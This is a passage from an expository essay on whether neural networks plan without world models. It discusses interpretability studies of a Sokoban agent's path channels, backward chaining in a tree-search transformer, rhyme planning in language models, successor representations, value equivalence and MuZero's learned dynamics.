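| The agent's own route | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, though some worked much better than others. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent down the long one. But the trained directions did much better on average at every layer, and the maps decoded after the interventions showed the new route. The agent therefore seems to have changed its plan and then followed it.

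These levels were simple, and each left the agent one obvious alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult standard levels by trying to change the direction of individual moves. Altering the plan for a box changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without leaving the box obviously stuck. Altering the plan for the agent's own movement worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count. This suggests that on these harder levels the plan for the boxes mostly determines where the agent goes. When the researchers forced a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

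Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during training, one for every million moves up to 50 million. The copies whose plans probes could read well also gained most from extra time. This fits the planning account, but both measures could rise together just because the network was getting better at the game.

### How the network builds a path

Probes can read a plan without showing how the network arrives at it. Researchers later traced this process through the weights of a network of the same design, trained for two billion steps.

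The network stores its plan in **path channels**, each of which represents pushing a box in one direction. A high value on a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. The plan can be read directly from these values, without a probe.

A simplified row of six squares shows how a path grows. The box is on square 1 and the target is on square 6, with open floor between them.

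1. The network's first stage recognises the box and the target. It puts a positive value on square 1 of the "push right" channel, where the box could start moving right, and another on square 5, because a box pushed right off square 5 lands on the target.
2. One set of kernels extends the path forward. If a box is pushed right off square 1, it will be on square 2, so these kernels copy the value from 1 to 2.
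3. Another set extends the path backward. A box can reach square 5 from square 4, so these kernels copy the value from 5 to 4.
4. On the next update, both ends reach square 3 and the path is complete.

Paths in real levels also have to turn. Separate kernels carry a path from one direction's channel into another's, for instance from "push right" to "push down". Their weights are much smaller than those of the kernels that extend a path in a straight line, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

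Walls produce negative values. The kernels that extend a path also carry negative values along it, so a dead end weakens the path that led there. In one large level, a path growing backward from a target reached a junction where it could go straight up or turn. The kernels for going up were stronger, so the path went up, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back toward the junction and weakened the upward route. The other route became active and eventually joined the path growing from the box.

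To check this explanation, the researchers made the values at the second wall positive. The network no longer gave up the blocked route, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold pushes more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% for channels that hold nearer ones. The second figure may be lower because negative values in the near-term channels also help the network choose between routes and avoid getting boxes stuck.

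**The network chooses between routes** through connections that make near-term channels suppress one another. If a box could go either right or down from the same square, the direction with the higher value pushes the other's value lower until only one is left. The researchers built a level in which going down then right and going right then down were equally good. Both routes appeared at first, but a small difference between them quickly grew and one disappeared. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

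The longer-term channels don't take part in this competition, so they can hold a later push while the network handles an earlier one. Suppose a box has to be pushed right from a square now, and a box has to be pushed down from the same square 20 steps later. A near-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. Once the agent has made the first push, the value that was suppressing the second disappears, and the second push moves into the near-term channel.

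The network then turns the plan into a move. To push a box down, the agent has to stand directly above it, so other channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square, and extend a route from the agent to the box. Another group of channels picks out the direction planned for the agent's current square and spreads it across the board, and the final layers use it to select the next move. After the move, the new image of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

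The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights. The suppression between directions was already in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps, and it kept getting stronger afterward.

### Removing the plan

The researchers also measured how much the network depends on these channels. They divided all 96 channels into 59 that carry plans and 37 others, then replaced the activations in one group at a time with values cached from a single step.

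| Channels replaced | Number | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| All plan channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |
| Random selection of plan channels | 37 | 41.3% |

The random selection controls for group size, since there are more plan channels than other channels and replacing more channels could do more damage whatever they contain. With 37 channels replaced in each case, replacing plan channels still did about four times as much damage as replacing the others.

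Together with the experiments on walls and competing routes, this is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers predicted what particular weights do, changed them or the values they pass on, and saw the plan change accordingly. They also found that directly changing the path channels controlled the network's behaviour better than the earlier probes had, because the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

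### Which transitions the network knows

A complete transition model of Sokoban would give the whole board after any move, with new positions for the agent and any box it pushed and everything else unchanged.

The weights contain parts of this function. The kernels encode how positions change, so that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and similar kernels encode the agent's movement. The negative values encode that some moves are impossible, such as pushing a box into a wall. The network learned these facts about what actions do without being trained to predict the next board.

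The mechanism doesn't work out the whole board after an imagined push. When a path extends from square 1 to square 2, the channel records that a box on square 2 should go right. It doesn't produce a second board with square 1 empty and square 2 occupied, then use that board to work out the next push. The network gets a complete new board only by making a real move and receiving the next image. This is a little like Brooks's robots, which sensed the state of the world instead of keeping track of it internally.

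The dissection is incomplete, so it doesn't rule out a fuller model somewhere in the network. About a fifth of the channels have no clear interpretation, although they seem to matter little. The researchers can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, even though it sometimes alternates between boxes in a way that saves steps. That behaviour might depend on knowledge of how boxes affect one another that nobody has found yet.

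### Bigger boards and boxes in the way

If the network applies a few local rules over and over, it should be able to plan on boards larger than any it trained on. Its final layers accept only the original 10×10 grid (8×8 without the outer walls), so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the third layer.

The large level with the two walls, described above, was one such board. The network solved it at 20×20 but failed when the same level was enlarged to 30×30 and 40×40. The values in the path channels faded as the path grew longer, and the plan stopped growing before its two ends met. Training had only required paths that fit on a small board.

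The researchers then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's channels by 1.2. The values persisted over longer distances, and the network solved the 40×40 version without further training. On zigzag levels, where the agent has to push boxes along a winding corridor, the same change raised the largest size the network could solve from 15×15 to 25×25. But with a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40×40 board got stuck in a loop, while values elsewhere changed chaotically.

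This repair was easy, which suggests that the network's movement rules were already adequate for a larger board, but the signal was too weak for the network to use them. A planner can fail on a large map without having a bad model of it.

Levels in which boxes interfere with one another are difficult in a different way. In one level described by Taufeeque and colleagues, pushing box A toward its target at the wrong moment blocks the way for box B. The network fails this level if it starts immediately, but solves it after six thinking steps. In another level, the network keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues compare such interference to Sussman's anomaly, a classic planning problem in which pursuing each part of a goal separately undoes or obstructs another.

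I'd expect this second failure from a network that finds a route for each box without predicting how the board will look after the first box arrives. But that description must be incomplete. Most Sokoban levels require some coordination, and the small loss on levels with seven boxes would be hard to explain if the network ignored interactions between boxes altogether.

### Search, or distances spreading over a grid?

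The weights are consistent with two interpretations. The network may be searching with a partial, local model of how boxes move. Or it may have learned a heuristic that happens to suit grids, in which signals spread from boxes and targets, walls block them, and the agent follows the first trail that connects.

Taufeeque and colleagues leaned toward the second reading in 2024, though with low confidence. They count a network as searching if it chooses among several plans by predicted outcome, even if it uses only heuristics or a partial model. They found a plan that changed over time, but no sign of several plans at once and no mechanism for comparing them. Their probes also found no values attached to individual plans. The number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions the A* algorithm had to examine.

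The later work on the weights is evidence against much of this. In the level with two equally good routes, both are present at once, and suppression between channels selects one. The researchers also suggest that the values in the path channels partly serve as a value function, since targets raise them, walls lower them and the higher value wins. This was part of their case for calling the network a mesa-optimizer.

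The comparison with A* is also not strong evidence against search, because A* examines positions one at a time, while this network extends many paths at once. The time the network needs should therefore depend more on path length than on the number of positions to examine. Levels that needed more thinking steps did tend to have longer solutions.

The second reading is right that the network's evaluation is crude. Training penalised every extra step, but the path values don't measure a route's length. The network usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one because its signal arrived with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares left and the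 shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one. A planner that compared total lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times.

The grid also does a lot of the work. Because the same kernels apply on every square, the network had to learn only once that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the solve rate dropped from 99% to 74%. A network for a task without such a regular layout might have to learn something quite different. (Bush and colleagues do report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory, and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but both of those cases still involve a grid.)

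I think the first reading is closer to the truth, because spreading a signal over a grid can itself be a form of search. The forward search on the five-street map also spread outward from its starting point and stopped when it reached the goal. A learned rule of thumb would score a route without following where it leads. In this network, the score changes because a path has run into a particular wall in the current level, and removing the effect of that wall changes the plan. The network forms candidate routes, checks them against the level's obstacles, and uses the result to choose between them.

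The network demonstrably searches over routes for boxes, but nobody has shown that it searches over sequences of whole boards, as a conventional Sokoban program does. This supports the claim that planning needs some knowledge of transitions, but is evidence against the stronger claim that it needs a complete transition model.

The network provides less evidence about coherence. Its kernels apply the same rule everywhere, so where a pushed box lands can't depend on how it reached its square. That part of the model is about as consistent as a model can be. Yet the network can behave differently on identical boards. In the level where box A can block box B, the six thinking steps leave the board unchanged, but the network fails without them and succeeds with them. An observer who expected one response to each board might conclude that the network's model of the game was incoherent, when the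 network failed because it hadn't finished forming its plan.

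## Planning backward from the goal

The Sokoban network extends its paths from both ends. At the target end, it works out where a box would have to be just before reaching the target. Computer scientists call it backward chaining when a planner uses this method alone. The backward search on the five-street map worked this way and found S-B-D-G without computing where any sequence of turns would take the car.

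Classical planning programs have worked this way for decades. They use hand-written descriptions that list each action's preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects. Suppose the driver at S has to collect a parcel at B and take it to G. The program starts from the goal, "car at G, parcel in car", and looks for an action that could complete it.

1. Driving D→G would, if the car were at D with the parcel in it.
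2. Driving B→D would bring that about, if the car were at B with the parcel in it.
3. Loading the parcel would bring that about, if the car and the parcel were both at B.
4. Driving S→B would bring that about, if the car were at S and the parcel at B.

Those last conditions hold now, so the program reverses the list to get its plan. Each stage contains only the conditions that the rest of the plan depends on, so the program never describes a complete state. For example, it leaves out where the other cars are. This makes backward chaining a promising candidate for planning without a world model.

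### A network that climbs trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found backward chaining in a trained network. Their task uses binary trees, in which every node except the root has one parent and no node has more than two children. The street map is a small example, with S as its root. Each tree in their task had 16 nodes and 15 edges. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal (a node without children) and the root, and the network must write out the path from the root to the goal.

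The network is a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million weights. It was trained on 150,000 random trees with their edges in shuffled order, and then gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in the training set. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because Brinkmann and colleagues' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, and the training set contained fewer than one in a million billion of them.

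Going forward from the root is hard because a node with two children offers a choice, and the right choice depends on a goal that may be many edges away. Going backward from the goal involves no choices. The network exploits this with its attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in the text to another. It has one head in each layer. Given the street map, with the car at S and the goal at G, they would work like this:

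1. The head in layer 1 copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of G in "D→G" now also holds D. It also copies the goal, G, to the last position in the prompt, where the network produces its answer.
2. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends at G and copies its start, D, to the last position.
3. The head in layer 3 finds the edge that ends at D and copies B to the last position.
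4. B is a child of S, where the car is now, so the network outputs B. It then runs again to choose the next node.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree **deduction heads**. Each one climbs a single edge. Because layer 1 does the copying, a six-layer network can climb at most five edges before it answers.

Probes support the account of layer 1. A probe at the position of an edge's end node scored 0.11 at identifying the edge before that layer and 1.00 after it, where 1 is perfect. But a probe can't show that the later heads climb the tree, so the researchers tested this with causal scrubbing. This method replaces an activation with one from a different input that should carry the same information if the hypothesis is right.

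Under this hypothesis, the head in layer 4, for instance, should write the node three edges above the goal and nothing else that matters. To test this, the researchers moved the head's output between runs on two trees that had the same node in that place but differed otherwise. If the head also carried other information about its tree, the swap should have damaged the answer. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, measured from a baseline of uniform guessing. Like ordinary activation patching, this test shows that an activation matters, but it also checks what the activation represents.

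### Longer paths, and a rule of thumb

Some paths in a 16-node tree have more than five edges. On these paths, the heads in the first four layers still behaved as the hypothesis predicts, but those in the last two layers didn't, and scrubbing them made the network assign high probability to wrong answers.

To handle longer paths, the network traces the path backward from several nodes at once. It uses prompt positions it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Suppose the path runs from node 1 to node 8, with the car at 1 and the goal at 8. After four layers, the last position holds 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a register token that happened to start at 5 holds 5, 4, 3 and 2. Both include 5, so the last layers can join them and find that the next node is 2.

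Each register token's starting node is set before the goal is available, because each position can read only what comes earlier in the prompt and the goal comes after the edges. A given register usually starts from the same node whatever the tree looks like. So part of the computation could serve many goals, and only the joining depends on the particular goal. Replacing the register tokens' contents with those from another tree did not affect paths of up to four edges, barely affected five-edge paths, and significantly impaired longer ones.

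The network also has a fallback that does no chaining but in effect steers away from children that are dead ends. In the last two layers, the heads attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its start node and lowers the score of its end node. At S on the street map, A→C raises A and lowers C, B→D raises B and lowers D, and D→G raises D and lowers G. A and B get equal scores, so the rule can't separate them. On the copy of the map without A→C, no edge raises A, so the rule correctly favours B.

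This is a decent guess on long paths, because a long path uses up most of the 16 nodes and leaves few for side branches, so a wrong turn often leads straight to a dead end. The 99.7% accuracy therefore comes from backward chaining, joined fragments and a rule of thumb. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upward, but their preliminary checks suggest that the model handles other orders with similar mechanisms and different register tokens.

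### What training can and can't find

One trained network shows that backward chaining can arise, but not that training will reliably produce it. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that training does reliably produce it in a simpler setting, where a one-layer transformer writes down each step before taking the next.

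For the path from goal to root, one attention head is enough. The head compares the current node with the end of every edge, giving a match a score of α and everything else a score of 0. It then weights each position in proportion to e raised to its score. The street map takes up seven positions, one for each street and one each for the root and the goal. When the current node is G, the street D→G gets a weight of

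e^α / (e^α + 6),

which is about 96% for α = 5 and 99.97% for α = 10. The head copies out that street, D becomes the current node, and the process repeats. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent drives the weights toward this solution, and that the result works on unseen trees. To give the path from root to goal, the network first writes it backward and then reverses it. This takes a second head, which detects when the path has reached the root and switches from one stage to the other.

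The proof doesn't cover Brinkmann and colleagues' network, which climbs as many as five edges internally before writing anything. The proof also assumes an easier input, in which the two ends of each edge are already joined into a unit. Still, it shows that a network can learn the basic step of backward chaining, looking up what leads to a given node, through ordinary training.

Results are worse on less orderly graphs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) trained small transformers on graphs in which a node can have several parents. Given a start and a goal, the network had to predict the next node on a path between them. A problem's difficulty depends on its lookahead, roughly the number of steps a solver has to explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

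Performance depended heavily on the training examples. A network trained on random graphs, which rarely need much lookahead, did poorly on harder problems, even at depths it had occasionally seen. A network of the same design became almost perfect when its training set had equal numbers of problems at every depth and gave no advantage to shortcuts. One trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also solve problems that needed 13 or 14, but no more.

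These networks learned a different algorithm from the tree climber. They compute the set of nodes that can be reached from each node, for all nodes at once, and each layer enlarges the sets by merging them. On the street map, one round gives A the set {A, C}, B the set {B, D} and D the set {D, G}. The next round merges B's set with D's to give {B, D, G}. At S, the network can then choose the street to B, because G is in B's set but not in A's. Because merging can double the number of steps a set covers, a few layers can in principle cover very long paths.

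With eight layers and a fixed width, though, the chance of successful training fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. Wider networks didn't help, at least on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Letting the network write out its search step by step made the task easier to learn, but it still struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained tiny networks from scratch and acknowledge that much larger ones, or other training methods, might do better. The result is a reason not to assume that networks learn to search whenever a task requires it, but it is weak evidence about large language models.

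### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model writes one word at a time, but some texts are easier to write with the end in mind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

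The researchers traced the computation through features, which are units in an approximate copy of the network. Each feature mostly responds to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", part of the comparison that leads up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

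This looks like backward planning, and having two candidate words makes it closer to search than the tree network's single chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously calls it some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published examples are successes selected from a larger set.

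Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in models whose weights are public, with mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations for first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at one position near the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it had ended in the original rhyme before.

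That alone might only change how the model represents the first line's sound, which it could then use when it reached the last word. So they also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It picked the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models plan this way.

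Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to produce both that word and a context that suits it. The largest Qwen-3 model they studied, with 14 billion weights, meets this standard over a very short distance. Before completing "Someone who handles financial records is", it activates features for "accountant", and these lead it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, however, changing the rhyme features changed the final word but did not make the rest of the line suit it better. The models mostly began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme from the first line as the second was ending.

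The two studies cover some of the same models, and part of their disagreement probably comes from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have masked any help from the words before it. Maar and colleagues' test isolates those words better, but it shows only that they favour the rhyme to some degree, which falls far short of showing that the model builds the line around its ending.

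In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger models they tested. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion weights. Most of the models therefore seem to carry information about the rhyme at the line break without using it. Making the swap at the last word of the first line instead worked well in the largest models. The swaps covered only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found that intervening at the line break worked well in only a few models, including Gemma-3-27B.

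Even the clearest of these cases provides little evidence about world models. When a model writes a poem, the state is the text so far, and writing a word adds it to the text. The model doesn't have to learn this. It does have to learn which phrases tend to lead to "rabbit", and ordinary text contains plenty of examples.

### Distances and expected visits

An agent can also pursue many goals by storing the distance to each one. A driver can learn these distances from past trips. If a trip started from S toward B and reached G after three streets, the distance from S to G by that route is at most three. If the driver later finds a shorter way from B to G, the stored distance from S can decrease too. At each intersection, the driver takes the street with the smallest stored distance to the current goal.

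Such a table adapts immediately when the goal changes, provided that earlier trips covered the new goal. It directs a driver at S toward B if the goal is G, and toward A if the goal is C. But if the city closes B→D, the table still gives a distance of three from S to G by way of B, so the driver goes to B and gets stuck. Finding the closed street corrects the entry at B, but the entry at S stays wrong until the driver updates it from B's. On a long route, the driver has to correct the entries one intersection at a time, working back from the closure.

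**Successor representations** store expected visits instead of distances. For each starting point, the table records how often the agent expects to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. If each further street multiplies the count by 0.9, the table lists 0.9 visits to C and none to G for a car starting at A. For a car starting at B, it lists 0.9 visits to D and 0.81 to G. To find a starting point's value, the agent multiplies each count by the reward in that state and adds the results.

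With a reward of 10 at G, A is worth 0 and B is worth 8.1, so the driver at S turns toward B. If the reward moves to C, A is worth 9 and B is worth 0, so the driver turns toward A without any new learning. A driver relying on a stored value for each intersection couldn't adjust this way, because each value combines where the car will go with how good it is to be there.

The expected visits also depend on the driver's habits. If the driver always turned toward B at S, the table would list no visits to C from S. Someone elsewhere in the city who wanted to reach C would see no reason to drive to S, even though the route through S exists. A closed street causes the same problem as before, because the table still lists 0.81 expected visits to G from B.

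| What the agent uses | If the goal moves | If a street closes |
|---|---|---|
| One memorised route | Fails | Fails if the street is on the route |
| Distances to many goals | Adapts if it has learned the new goal | Fails until it relearns the distances |
| Successor representation | Adapts, within the limits of old habits | Fails until it relearns the visits |
| List of streets, searched at run time | Adapts | Adapts once the list is corrected |

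None of these tables looks like a transition model, but the successor representation is one in disguise. Let P be the table of probabilities for the next intersection, given the driver's habits, and M the table of expected visits. With a discount γ, here 0.9,

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Anyone who has M can solve for P, which is (I − M⁻¹)/γ. A complete and exact table of visits therefore contains all the one-step probabilities. They are averages over the driver's choices, though, so they don't show which turn of the wheel leads where.

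The reachable sets in Saparov and colleagues' networks are a cruder version of the same idea, without counts or discounts. The important difference is that the network builds its sets from scratch for each prompt, using the streets listed there, so a closed street would be missing from the list and from every set.

### Many parents and random outcomes

Backward chaining is unusually easy in a tree because each node has at most one parent. Suppose the city adds a street from A to D, so that both A and B lead there. A deduction head looking for the edge that ends at D would now find two. It would have to pick one or blend them, which its training didn't prepare it to do. A general backward search has to follow both. If every node had four parents, five steps back from the goal could produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different paths. Backward search is harder still when many states satisfy the goal. Chess,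 for example, has too many possible checkmates for a player to start by listing them all.

Because each node has only one parent, the tree network may also not be searching at all. If runtime search means comparing candidates, climbing from the goal to its parent doesn't qualify, because there is never a second candidate. The network does follow a chain of consequences toward a goal it receives at run time, which is more than a memorised policy does. It is fair to call that planning, but a borderline case of search. The argument for calling it search is stronger for networks that handle several parents, because they have to determine which branch connects to the goal.

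Random outcomes cause a different problem. With the roadworks at S, a driver who turns toward B gets there only 70% of the time and otherwise ends up at A. Backward chaining still returns S-B-D-G, since each step of that route is possible. But A leads only to the dead end at C, so the plan fails 30% of the time. If a slower road from S always reached G, a driver who cared most about arriving should take it.

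A planner can still work backward here by calculating the best chance of success at each intersection. The chance is 1 at D and B and 0 at A, so turning toward B at S has a 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 chance of success, while the slower road has a chance of 1. Randomness increases the transition knowledge that backward planning requires, because the planner needs the probability of every outcome of each action, including outcomes that lead away from the goal.

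### Is this planning without a model?

Backward chaining doesn't need forward simulation. Brinkmann and colleagues' network finds its next move without computing where the available moves would lead, and causal scrubbing provides good evidence for that account. If "world model" means a simulator that runs forward in time, the network is a counterexample to the claim that planning needs one.

Backward planning does need transition knowledge. A forward planner uses the edge D→G to work out that the car can get from D to G, and a backward planner uses the same edge to work out that a car at G could have come from D. The tree network is unusual only in that it gets such facts from the prompt. Its weights contain a procedure for using whatever map the prompt supplies, but no map of any particular tree, so an auditor who searched the weights for a stored map would find nothing, even though the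 network plans.

The network also doesn't need the whole map. To climb five edges, it needs only the five on the path, out of 15. But those five have to be right, and working backward doesn't help when they aren't. If the list of streets includes the false street A→G, a backward search finds two ways into G on its first step, one from D and one from A. A is only one street from S, so the search completes S-A-G while the true route still lacks a street, and the driver ends up at the dead end.

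## Models that are inaccurate but good enough to plan with

The false street A→G strands the driver because it changes which turn looks best at S. A model can contain larger errors and do no harm, as long as it still ranks the better action first.

Suppose the driver at S looks one street ahead and scores the intersection she expects to reach. As in the example of expected visits, G is worth 10 and each street on the way there multiplies that by 0.9, so D is worth 9 and B is worth 8.1, while A and C are worth nothing. A left turn leads to A and a right turn leads to B, but her model predicts C for left and D for right. Both predictions are wrong, but she compares 0 with 9 and correctly turns right.

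This model overrates the right turn, giving it 9 instead of 8.1. An even stranger model, in which a right turn takes the car straight to G with probability 0.81 and to C otherwise, gets the score exactly right, because 0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × 0 = 8.1. No street from S leads to either place, but no one could detect that mistake from the scores alone.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. It uses the Bellman update, a standard calculation that revises the value of a state by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number, the update at state s is

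T<sub>π</sub>v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)].

The Bellman update for a policy π, and a function that assigns a value to each state, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over π's actions and the environment's transitions. A model has its own version of the update, which uses its predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if the two versions agree for every policy and function in those sets.

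The model with the jump to G passes this test for the values above, as long as it is correct about the other intersections. The model in which turning right leads to D fails the test, but the driver makes the same turn with either model. So value equivalence is sufficient for a correct ranking, but not necessary.

The more policies and functions a model has to serve, the fewer models qualify. With two actions at each of the six intersections, a model of the street map covers 12 combinations of intersection and action. Each combination needs six probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves five free numbers, or 60 in all. If the model has to serve one value function under both actions, every combination gains an equation, and at most 48 free numbers remain. Two functions leave at most 36, and five sufficiently different ones leave none. For |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions,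 Grimm and colleagues prove that the number of free dimensions is at most

|S|(|S||A| − mk),

counting only policies and functions that aren't combinations of the others. (Their bound is slightly loose because it ignores the fact that probabilities add up to 1.) When m = |A| and k = |S|, only the true transition function is left.

Adding a value function for a second goal can rule out a model that was good enough for the first. If the driver wants to reach D, then D is worth 10, B is worth 9, and G is worth nothing because no street leads back from it. The model with the jump now scores both turns at S as 0, so it works for trips to G but not for trips to D. Adding policies can also rule out models, since a model that only has to evaluate the policy of always turning right can contain anything about left turns. Richens and colleagues' theorem fits this pattern because it recovers the true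 transition function only from agents that handle many different goals.

A planner with one fixed reward can use a model that meets a weaker condition. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) drops the separate set of functions and requires only that each policy have the right long-run value in the model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model guarantees optimal planning if it gives the right value for every policy that never randomises. The model with the jump meets this condition for trips to G.

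### When a worse description makes a better plan

Training a model to describe the world as accurately as possible can hurt planning if the model is too small to get everything right. Grimm and colleagues prove this with a very restricted model. A queue of cars illustrates the proof. Each minute, a car stays in the queue with probability 0.5, leaves to the east with probability 0.4, or leaves to the west with probability 0.1. The model has one adjustable number, the probability of staying, and always splits the rest evenly between east and west.

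| | Stays | Leaves east | Leaves west |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model that best fits the data | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value-equivalent model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If only leaving to the east has value, the value-equivalent model is exactly right about that outcome, although it is badly wrong about the other two. The model that best fits the data underrates the queue by more than a third.

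In experiments with simple tasks, including moving between four rooms and catching a falling object, models with limited capacity were also better for planning when they were trained for value equivalence than when they were trained to predict the next state. The advantage was especially clear when capacity was tightly limited.

### MuZero's invented rules

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, applies the idea on a large scale. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it no rules for any of these games. Its network has three parts:

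- a representation function, which turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state;
- a dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and an imagined action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward;
- a prediction function, which takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

Before each move, a search procedure written by engineers tries sequences of actions in this model. Each simulation follows promising actions until it reaches a new hidden state, evaluates that state, and uses the result to revise the estimates for the actions that led there. MuZero then favours the action the simulations tried most often.

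Training gives the dynamics function consecutive actions from real play, five steps at a time. At each step, it adjusts the network so that the predicted reward matches the actual reward, the predicted value matches the later outcome, and the policy matches the one the search produced. Nothing in this procedure trains the hidden state to resemble the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, search with MuZero's learned model performed as well as search with a perfect model, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Extra search helped much less in Atari video games, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate for Atari.

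MuZero is a good test of how accurate a searcher's model has to be, because it undoubtedly searches. But it didn't learn its search procedure, so it isn't evidence that training produces search.

### What the model gets wrong

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They tested the models by comparing the discounted reward predicted for a sequence of actions with the discounted reward those actions actually earn.

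The error was close to zero over short sequences of an agent's usual actions. It grew with longer sequences, so the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data. The researchers then tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. Predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate value estimates for the policies that the same agents adopted later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low score.

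To see how much the model itself contributes to planning, they replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random play inside the model. They then ran the search both with guidance from the agent's learned policy and as a "free search" that initially gave every action equal weight.

| Game | Free search in the learned model | Search guided by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly worked, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the policy alone, but worse than with the true model |
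| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone, but worse than with the true model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

The learned policy helps because it keeps the search near familiar actions. At each point, the search picks the action with the highest

Q + cP√N/(1 + n),

where Q is the action's estimated value, P is its probability under the learned policy, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, and c is almost constant. Suppose two actions have the same Q, but the policy gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The search won't try the unlikely action until it has tried the likely one about 99 times. With equal weights, it tries the unlikely action on its second visit. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that guided searches followed sequences for which the model's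 predictions were more accurate.

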